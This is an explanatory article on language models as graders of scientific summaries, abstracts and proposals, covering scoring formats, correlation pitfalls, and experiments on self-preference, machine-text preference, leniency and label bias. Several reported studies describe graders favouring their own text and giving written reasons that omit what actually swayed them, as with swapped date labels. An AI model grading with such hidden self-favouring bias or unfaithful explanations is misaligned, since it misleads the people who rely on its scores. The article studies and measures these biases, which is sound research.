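# Language models as graders of scientific summaries and research proposals: self-preference, over-generous scores and how to check for them

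## What it means for a language model to grade a summary

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. When someone asks it to score a text, the model acts as a grader, which researchers also call an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for "large language model") or an "autograder". Graders now score summaries of scientific papers, literature reviews and research proposals.

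People use model graders mostly because readers who know a field are scarce. In *SciArena*, which describes a platform where researchers vote between model-written answers to questions about the literature, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call expert judgment slow and expensive, and add that test sets that depend on it stay small and soon go out of date. An early trial of model grading, *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), found that ChatGPT could grade in several of the formats human evaluators use, more cheaply and more reproducibly, though its performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) applied the same reasoning to proposals, using one model to predict a proposal's citation impact and another, GPT-5.1, to judge its originality. The impact grader matched human annotators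 in 46 of 60 choices and the originality grader in about 72%, which the study took as support for using both in place of people.

An agreement percentage like that doesn't show whether the disagreements lean in one direction. Random disagreements between the grader and the annotators average out over a larger sample, but a larger sample won't correct for a grader that always favors the more exciting proposal.

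### What goes into the prompt

A grading prompt normally contains the source text, the text to grade, the criteria and the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical template containing a description of the task, the text to grade, a sentence explaining what each score from 1 to 5 means and, optionally, a model answer with its score. These details affect the scores. When the model answer had a score between 1 and 4, three of the five graders tended to give the new text a similar score. Grading was most accurate when the model answer had full marks.

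The source text is the most important input for a language model grading a summary. Without it, the model can judge whether the summary is clear and plausible, but cannot check it against what the researchers found.

### One summary, three formats

In an invented example, a trial reports that a drug reduced symptoms in 60 adults, and a summary of the trial reads, "The drug cures the disease."

In direct scoring, the grader sees one text and gives it a number on a fixed scale. Here the prompt would include the trial report, the summary, a criterion such as "the summary claims no more than the trial showed", and a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a physician gives the summary a 1 and the grader gives it a 3. We can't tell from the number alone whether the grader missed the word "cures" or gave credit for brevity and clear prose. Asking for a written reason is of limited help, because the reason can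 omit something that influenced the grader. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of texts, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. In a creative-writing test, swapping the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and none of its written reasons mentioned the date.

In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two texts and picks the better one. An overclaim should be easier to catch beside a careful summary such as "In a trial of 60 adults, the drug reduced symptoms." A typical prompt, in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), gives the grader two summaries of one article and four criteria, and asks for a single-character verdict, with "E" for a tie. The researchers shuffled the order of the two texts because a grader may favour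 a text for its position, as it may for its length. Pairwise comparison only ranks the texts. If both summaries call the drug a cure, one can still win, and the result won't show that both are bad.

Which format works better depends on the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that GPT-4o agreed with human preferences more often when it compared two answers directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), while smaller models often did better with separate scoring.

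Rubric grading splits the verdict up. The grader answers separate questions about a text, often yes or no, and the answers add up to a score. For the drug trial the questions might be these:

- Does the summary identify the treatment?
- Does it give the number of participants?
- Does it report the outcome that the trial measured?
- Does every claim stay within the evidence?

When a model grades with a rubric, generous marks may come from the rubric's questions as much as from the model. "The drug cures the disease" earns one point out of four under one rubric, but could earn full marks under another that scored whether the summary was on topic, readable and useful to a patient. The prompt in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), which was used to grade answers to users' questions, gives its first three points for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question and answering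 its basic elements usefully. A confident overstatement can earn all three.

### Probability-weighted scoring

Before a grader prints a digit, the model assigns a probability to every digit it might print. Plain direct scoring keeps the digit and throws the probabilities away. Probability-weighted scoring keeps them: the score is the average of the scale points, each weighted by the model's probability for it, or

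score = Σ p(s) × s, summed over the points s of the scale.

Suppose the model assigns the "cures" summary a 10% probability of a score of 2, 30% of a 3, 45% of a 4 and 15% of a 5. The printed score is 4, but the weighted score is 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.8 + 0.75 = 3.65. For the careful summary, the probabilities are 5% for a 3, 55% for a 4 and 40% for a 5. The printed score is again 4, but the weighted score is 4.35, so the method ranks the careful summary higher even though the printed scores are tied.

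For summaries, the method originated with *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models several generations behind those of late 2026, to grade summaries of news articles. The prompt gave the task and one criterion, such as coherence from 1 to 5, followed by a list of evaluation steps that the model itself had written, the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score. When the score was simply the digit the model printed, one digit, often 3, dominated the results, and whole numbers produced many ties. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each possible score by its probability. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so they ran each prompt 20 times and used how often each score appeared instead. The GPT-4 version reached a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Weighting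 added little to this, since the correlation was 0.502 without it. GPT-3.5 gained more, from 0.346 to 0.401.

Later tests favour the weighted score more clearly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it beat the single most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. It helped less when the grader wrote out its reasoning first, because the reasoning tended to commit the model to one number. On one benchmark, the average spread of GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found weighted scores stronger in most runs, but each of the five scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, worked best for some combination of grader and dataset. The method is still used outside summarisation too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it to grade model responses from 0 to 100, so a 60% probability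 on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34.

The weighting makes scores more fine-grained but doesn't make them fairer, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on 5 will give a score close to 5 whatever the summary deserves.

### Why science is harder to grade than news

Any careful reader can check a summary of a news article against the article. Checking a summary of a clinical trial also takes knowledge of the subject, such as whether fewer symptoms amount to remission or whether 60 patients are many or few for that disease. Both language models and people may lack that knowledge. Three of the SciArena authors reviewed 150 votes from the platform's users and could not judge 17 of them because they did not know the subject. A person can decline to answer in such cases, but a model has no such option when the prompt demands a number from 1 to 5.

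Overstated claims also read well. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people and two models one-sentence research conclusions in a sweeping form ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense and in a hedged form. On a five-point scale of credibility, ChatGPT-5 rated the sweeping form about one point higher than laypeople did and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 0.7 higher, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated it slightly lower than laypeople. The models rated the two cautious forms nearly as generously, which suggests general generosity more than a preference for exaggeration. A separate question about how to word a finding gives better evidence of such a preference. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged claim 52% of the time, against 6% for the human participants, most of whom preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched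 those of the human participants.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every grader it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, regardless of whether they were correct. Caveats alone could therefore make an accurate summary lose to one that says "cures".

Researchers check a grader against a reference judgment, which can be a human score, a panel's vote, or the result of a program's test. In science, human reference judgments are often unreliable. On SciArena, a second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. For pairs of machine-produced research reports, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that two experts agreed on only 58% of judgments, while the grader agreed with an individual expert on 68%. The study used just ten pairs, so its figures are rough, but they show why modest agreement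 with one expert need not mean that the grader is inaccurate.

### Random error and the kinds of bias

If a grader's scores are sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low, its errors are random and tend to cancel out when you average over many summaries. A bias pushes scores in one direction, so it remains in the average. Grading the same summary repeatedly may not reveal the bias either, because the grader can give the same wrong score every time.

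Graders' biases differ in whose text they favor. Self-preference means that a grader overrates its own text more than it overrates text from others. Same-family preference is the same effect for text from models by the same developer or in the same model line. A preference for machine-written text means that the grader overrates text by any language model relative to text by people. Leniency means that the grader's scores are higher than the reference scores on average, whoever wrote the text.

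Suppose experts give each of four summaries of the drug trial a mark of 3. The table shows the marks a grader would give under each bias alone, if that bias changed a mark by one point.

| Bias | Grader's own summary | Same developer's other model | Another developer's model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-preference | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Same-family preference | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
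| Preference for machine-written text | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Leniency | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The grader's own summary gets a 4 under all four biases, so a high score for its own work doesn't show which bias is present. The score may not reflect bias at all if the summary is better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates self-preference only after accounting for human scores of the same texts and for how generously each grader scores in general.

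The G-Eval experiments are an early example of this ambiguity. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's news summaries higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries. Leniency alone would have raised both sets of scores, so it doesn't explain the gap. The result fits a preference for models of the same family and a preference for machine-written text equally well, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same developer and the comparison included no other company's model. The human judges also agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance.

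Including more authors in the comparison helps to separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for machine-written text in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between human-written and machine-written abstracts of scientific papers and generally favoured the machine-written ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. Favouring the machine-written abstracts is a bias only to the extent that they were no better than the human ones.

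Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. It may cause self-preference and is easy to confuse with it. A model could recognise its own summary and still mark it fairly. It could also favour that summary without recognising it, because the same habits affect how it writes and how it marks.

A grader is lenient only relative to a reference. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four graders and several clinicians judged whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four graders were more permissive than the stricter clinician, and three were more permissive than the clinicians' consensus. The difference was weaker when the graders were compared with the most lenient clinician.

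### Why a high correlation can hide generous grading

Studies usually report how well a grader tracks people as a correlation. Pearson's correlation takes each score's distance from its own rater's average and asks whether the two sets of distances rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x is the human score, y is the grader's, and the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, does the same sum on the order of the texts instead of their scores. Both subtract the averages before they compare anything, so neither can register that one rater's average is higher. The mean offset registers exactly that: it is the average of the grader's score minus the human score.

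Let people and a grader score five summaries, with "cures the disease" as summary A.

| Summary | People | Grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The human scores differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the grader's scores differ from theirs by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The products of the paired differences sum to 5. The squared differences sum to 10 for the human scores and 2.5 for the grader's, and the square root of 10 × 2.5 is 5. The correlation is therefore 5/5 = 1, and the rank correlation is also 1. However, the grader's scores are one point too high on average, with an error of two points on the worst summary and none on the best.

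The grader's scores here show both leniency and scale compression. Leniency means that they are a point too high on average, and scale compression means that they fit into two points the differences that people spread over four. Subtracting a point from every score would correct the leniency but not the compression, so A would still be a point too high and E would now be a point too low.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone who wants only the best of the five summaries will choose E from either set of scores. Someone who publishes every summary with a score of at least 3 would reject A and B based on the human scores, but would publish all five based on the grader's scores.

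*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested graders for both correlation and agreement with people. It asked 54 models to score answers to questions against a correct answer, and 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with people. Only 27 also passed a second test, which compared the models' scores with those of individual human raters and corrected for chance agreement. Reviews of the field often have only correlations to report. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies with correlations between graders and experts from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and warned against reading them as agreement. In extreme cases, generous scoring makes a correlation impossible to calculate. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reported that GPT-4 gave every summary from one system a 5 for consistency,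 so the scores had no variation.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) usefully reports correlation, offset and average error together for two small models. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with human ratings, a mean offset of +23.04 and an average error, ignoring direction, of 27.71. Most of its error therefore came from scoring too generously. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.340, an offset of +9.54 and an average error of 18.64, so its errors were more of a mix of too high and too low. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, well above either grader's correlation with human ratings, so checking one against the other would have made both look better than they were.

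## Experiments on whether models favour their own summaries

Most later work on self-preference starts from one experiment with news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether graders prefer their own text because they recognise it. The three models they tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the exact scores are out of date. Researchers still use the design and still argue over what it measures.

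### How the experiment worked

The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which pair every article with a human-written summary. Each model summarised the articles in one sentence of up to 30 words for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers matched the punctuation and capitalisation of the models' summaries to the human ones, which removed one easy clue to who wrote each summary.

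Each model also served as a grader. In the pairwise test, the researchers gave the grader the article, its own summary and a summary by another model or a person, without saying who wrote each, and asked which summary it preferred. The self-preference score is the average probability that the grader gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference. The researchers also asked the grader which summary in the same kind of pair it had written, and calculated a self-recognition score on the same scale. In the direct-scoring test, the grader rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5, with G-Eval's probability weighting. The researchers then divided the score for the grader's own summary by the sum of that score and the other summary's score.

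GPT-4 clearly preferred its own summaries, with pairwise scores of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Panickssery and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also favoured their own, but the averages in their appendix support this much less strongly. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 on XSUM but 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail, where it tended to prefer summaries by others. Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both datasets.

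The preference was smaller when the graders scored summaries one at a time. When GPT-4 scored XSUM summaries, its own received 51% of the combined score when paired with GPT-3.5's and 60% when paired with the human ones. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 4, those shares would mean about 3.8 for GPT-3.5's summary and 2.7 for the human one. In the pairwise test, too, all three graders favoured their own summaries most strongly over the human ones. A preference for machine-written text would explain this as well as self-preference does.

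The preprint had no human verdicts on the summaries, so it compared the scores from pairs of graders. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a preference score of 0.8 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's. If both graders applied the same standard, the two scores would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.3, so for some articles each model must prefer its own summary. The real scores also added up to more than 1. This shows that the graders disagree in a way that favours their own summaries, but not which grader is wrong.

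The final version of the paper added 900 human judgments from 20 annotators with humanities degrees, who compared pairs of machine summaries. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries more strongly than the annotators did, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that its preference is disproportionate to the difference in quality. This comparison is loose because GPT-4's averages also include pairs with human-written summaries, which the annotators did not judge.

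### Order of presentation

When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

Averaging over both orders stops position from favouring either text, but it also pulls the score towards 0.5. The journal version of *AI-AI Bias* gives the example of a grader that picks whichever text comes first 80% of the time and, in the other 20%, picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. Swapping the order splits the position-driven choices evenly between the two texts, so the overall preference for machine text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. That is close to 0.5, even though the grader picks the machine text 90% of the time when position doesn't decide its choice.

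Llama 2's score of about 0.51 is almost no evidence of whether it favours its own summaries, because on CNN/DailyMail its choice changed with the order of the summaries in practically every pair. The results for the other two graders are clearer if we count only the choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped. On the same dataset, GPT-4 chose its own summary in both orders in 88% of pairs and the other author's in 3%. GPT-3.5 chose its own in 15% and the other author's in 33%, and its choice in the remaining pairs depended on the order.

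### Whether recognition causes the preference

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people 73.5% of the time, but only when it had two texts to compare. When the prompt showed a single summary and asked whether the model had written it, GPT-4 nearly always answered no, even for its own summaries, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered yes for most summaries.

To test whether recognition affects preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles from one dataset, and tested them on the other 500. The paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy. The appendix supports this for GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's average probability for the right answer was only 0.45 on XSUM and 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

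Self-preference rose with self-recognition, roughly in a straight line, although the training did not involve judging quality. As controls, the researchers also trained the models on tasks unrelated to authorship: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The results for these models fell on the same line. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Training articles | Self-recognition | Self-preference |
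|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Its own summary | XSUM | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The more readable summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | CNN/DailyMail | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Panickssery and colleagues take the controls as evidence that the relationship between self-recognition and self-preference is not a side effect of training. The same rows of the table also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking by length whatever the question is. If its own highlights were usually the shorter ones, both scores would drop far below 0.5, as they do in the table, without recognition playing any part. The model trained to pick its own summary may likewise have been giving its newly learned answer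 to both questions.

Even before the training, the more confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written one of a pair of summaries, the more strongly it tended to prefer that summary, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. The researchers also considered whether the cause could run the other way, with a model recognising its summaries because they are better. If training had raised recognition by improving the model's writing, graders should have preferred the new summaries to those the model wrote before training. They slightly preferred the old ones, giving the new ones an average score of 0.46.

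The researchers then labelled each summary with its author's name, and in some runs swapped the two labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured the other summary when that summary was labelled as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The swap made little difference on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's preference went from 0.94 to 0.89, and it had no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset. The XSUM result shows that information about authorship can change a grader's verdict. Prompts in ordinary use have no such labels, and the test can't show that a grader infers the author without them.

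Panickssery and colleagues call their results evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference, but they don't claim to have proved it. A correlation could always come from some third property of the texts, and researchers can rule out only the properties they think of. It can also be unclear whether a property is a rival explanation. If a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, for example, wordiness is part of how recognition works. The experiment also compares whole models, so it doesn't show that a grader prefers a particular summary because it recognised that one. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears.

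### Familiarity as a rival explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that graders favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of word pieces in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to piece i after reading everything before it. If a model gives every piece a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every piece 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A model writes by choosing pieces that it finds likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A grader that simply liked predictable text would therefore seem to like itself.

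Comparing the grader's own text with other text of equal perplexity can show whether authorship matters in itself or only familiarity does. If authorship matters, the grader's own text should still win more often. Wataoka and colleagues ran this test on data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person voted between two models' answers. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often an answer won when the grader had written it and when another model had. The rates were similar for four of the six graders. Most of the graders also favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did, which suggests that quality doesn't fully explain the preference.

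GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models in the study. It agreed with the voters in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether familiarity explained this gap because GPT-4's developer did not make perplexities available. The study also used chat answers, which vary more than summaries of a single article do.

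In a later test, familiarity did not fully explain self-preference, at least for some kinds of text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of texts that were most predictable to each of nine graders, using a ratio on which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. A grader's own text may still have been the most familiar within that quarter, so familiarity could explain more of the self-preference than these ratios suggest. Self-preference was also stronger for text the grader recognised as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the programming tasks. This fits the recognition account, although a model may recognise its text because the text is familiar.

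Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a cue for the grader. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then graded one another's selections from 1 to 7. Although the models wrote no text, their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

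Without labels, seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the others', but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each grader, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points, excluding two graders that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. With those two included, it was 0.18. The adjustment measured quality by the models' collective scores, so it could not detect a preference that all ten shared.

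Chae and colleagues paired selections that a grader had scored about equally and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Every grader gave higher scores under the first label, by about 0.4 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. Graders can therefore favour work labelled as their own and still show no self-preference when the author is not named.

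In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested graders on medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. If recognition drove this preference, naming each answer's author should have strengthened it, but naming them reduced it by about 8%. The graders favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own, which makes a shared style or shared ideas about good evidence more likely causes than recognition of a particular author. Hiding the names would have done little to make these graders fairer. Graders may also rely on these preferences when they can't tell which text is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), a re-analysis of the earlier work, attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

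### Later experiments with summaries

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found that nine small models preferred machine summaries more strongly as those summaries moved away from human wording, which is what we would expect if graders favour familiar text. Five of the models wrote summaries of news stories and how-to articles, and all nine chose between these and the human-written ones, making more than 94,000 judgments in total. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the models to write about 100.

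The researchers measured how much each machine summary overlapped with the human one using four standard counts of shared words and short phrases, averaged into a score from 0 to 1. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55, so the researchers also asked models to rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases, which produced closer matches. A choice counted only if the grader made it with the two summaries shown in either order. Graders chose a machine summary more often the less it overlapped with the human one. This held for every grader except the smallest, a Gemma model with a billion parameters. The graders preferred even this smallest model's summaries to the human ones, so most of the effect is a preference for machine-written text in general. They rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap.

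Any grader with a preference would show part of this pattern. When two summaries are nearly identical, a grader has little basis for preferring one and tends to choose by position. Fang and colleagues found this at high overlap, where the larger models tended to choose the last summary and the smaller ones the first. For Mistral's model, consistent choices of the machine summary fell below 25% once the overlap score passed 0.5. The rise at low overlap therefore shows that the graders' preference depends on a visible difference between the texts. It doesn't show that the preference is mistaken, because no person judged the summaries and the human one was just the reference supplied with the dataset. The researchers also didn't measure perplexity, so familiarity remains a plausible explanation that their data can't confirm.

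Not all models favour their own summaries. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four graders on summaries of 150 English and Chinese documents from six domains, including news, meetings and medical papers. To measure self-preference, they subtracted the other graders' average score for a model's summaries from the score the model gave them. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. YESciEval, which tests graders of scientific answers, found no self-preference.

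Min and colleagues' measure does not separate self-preference from leniency, so a model that scores all summaries generously will appear to favour its own, and one that scores them harshly will appear to underrate its own. Human annotators had judged the same summaries and found Claude's more faithful to the source than Llama's (89% against 84% in English), but the study used other models, not these annotations, as the reference for measuring bias. It also reports the bias by language and not by domain, so the result for medical papers is unknown. Medical papers were the hardest for people to judge as well, with agreement between annotators on whether a summary was faithful at 0.46, compared with 0.67 for news (1 is perfect agreement).

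### Choosing and scoring scientific abstracts

The closest equivalent with scientific text is the experiment on abstracts in *AI-AI Bias*. The researchers gave a model the full text of 100 papers without their abstracts and asked it to write an abstract for each. In separate prompts, they then showed a grader the original abstract and the model's version and asked which paper belonged in a literature review with room for only one. Since both abstracts described the same paper, any consistent choice had to come from how they were written.

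At first, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals. A grader could have preferred these simply because they included more of the paper, so the researchers added a word limit that brought them to roughly the same length as the originals.

The journal version compares the models' choices with those of human readers.

| Author of the machine abstract | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
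|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the bias is at most the difference between the columns, which is 17 points for GPT-4 and 11 for GPT-3.5. The gap was much larger for product descriptions, where models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time and people chose it 36% of the time.

The human figures come from only six research assistants per type of text, and the counting method may have widened the gap between humans and models. In the earlier preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, the assistants chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the original 88 times, and expressed no preference 24 times. The preprint reports GPT-4's share as 60%, which includes the undecided votes in the total. Without them, the share is 65%. The models' percentages exclude answers with no clear choice, so if the journal version used the same method, the mismatch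 accounts for several points of the gap. In the preprint, the researchers called the abstract results inconclusive because the models might simply write better abstracts. In the journal version, they treat the gap as evidence of bias but still describe the human test as preliminary.

GPT-4 did not favour its own abstracts more than two models from other developers did. In the preprint, GPT-4 chose them 77% of the time, while Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B chose them 82% of the time. This result agrees with the later re-analysis in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*.

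Information about human authors also affects the scores that models give abstracts. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, asked four models to score abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They then repeated the scoring with an invented CV for the first author, either distinguished or undistinguished, or with a famous researcher's name in place of the real one. Undistinguished CVs had the most consistent effect, which was to lower scores. Famous names raised scores less often, and distinguished CVs had the weakest effect. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, was the least affected.

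This is prestige bias, not self-preference, because no grader was scoring its own text. Like the label tests, it shows that a grader can mark an identical text differently when the prompt includes information about the author. Leaving out names and CVs is an easy precaution when grading real abstracts.

The size of the effect is uncertain because many abstracts already had the top score, so their scores could not rise. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. This can exaggerate both effects. An abstract may be in the lowest tenth partly because of a quirk in how the grader responded to the original prompt, and almost any change to the prompt could then raise its score. A neutral CV of similar length would have shown how much of the change came simply from adding text. The many top scores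 look generous, but the study collected no human scores to check them against.

### When the preferred text may be better

A self-preference score doesn't show whether a model chooses its own summaries because it is biased or because they are better. Suppose a model's summaries are better than its rival's for 75 of 100 articles. If the model grades perfectly accurately, it will choose its own summaries 75 times. If they are better for only 50 articles and it still chooses them 75 times, it is biased, but its score is the same.

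Human preferences are a limited check on whether a model favours its own summaries. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, readers chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time. GPT-4's summary may have been better for 57% of the articles, or it may have been slightly better for nearly all of them, with readers often missing the difference. In the second case, a grader that chose GPT-4 almost every time would be more accurate than the readers. The 17-point gap for GPT-4's abstracts is ambiguous in the same way.

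Human readers and model graders can also make the same mistake. Both may favour an abstract that clearly states that a drug "cures" a disease, even if the trial's results don't support the claim, and their agreement would make the grader look unbiased. Finding the error requires a check that doesn't depend on human or model preferences, such as comparing each text's claims with the trial's results.

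## Experiments with an independent verdict on quality

Some researchers have studied self-preference on tasks like maths and programming, where an answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it and a program can check it without judging the prose. This lets them count only the cases in which a grader chooses its own answer over a better one.

No program can determine which of two translations is better, so the verdict has to come from an outside panel. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has three models that wrote none of the texts vote on each pair, and takes the majority vote as the "gold judgment". This is weaker evidence than a program's result, because the panel may share the grader's preferences.

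### How much self-preference is deserved

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered every question, then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The seven were the same for every grader, so none could appear to favour itself less just because its rivals were stronger. The graders saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If a grader picked a different winner in each order, the researchers also counted that as a tie.

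The models that got more answers right chose their own answers more often (correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three sets of questions) and were also more accurate graders. To see how much of the preference was deserved, Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, chose its own maths answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the two models chose their own answers on facts and code, those answers were correct between 81% and 89% of the time.

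When the same Qwen model had to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it preferred its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on facts. This is compatible with the 97%, which is a share of the cases where the model chose its own answer, whereas the 86% and 73% are shares of the cases where its answer was wrong. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and chooses its own answer in all 95. It is wrong in the other five and chooses its own answer in four of them. It has then chosen its own answer 99 times and been correct in 96% of those choices, but it has also preferred 80% of its wrong answers to correct ones.

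Even the 86% may not be self-preference. A model that gets a problem wrong often doesn't know how to solve it, so it may fail to recognise a correct solution no matter who wrote the wrong one. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how the grader treats other models' wrong answers to the same problem.

### Separating the two kinds of error

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes that comparison. It defines bias as how often the grader chooses its own text minus how often that text is really better, and splits this into two terms:

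bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of pairs in which the grader's own text is better. ILSP ("illegitimate self-preference") is how often the grader chooses its own text when that text is worse, and LSP ("legitimate self-preference") is how often it does so when that text is better. The term before the minus sign measures undeserved preference for the grader's own text, and the term after it measures deserved preference that the grader did not show.

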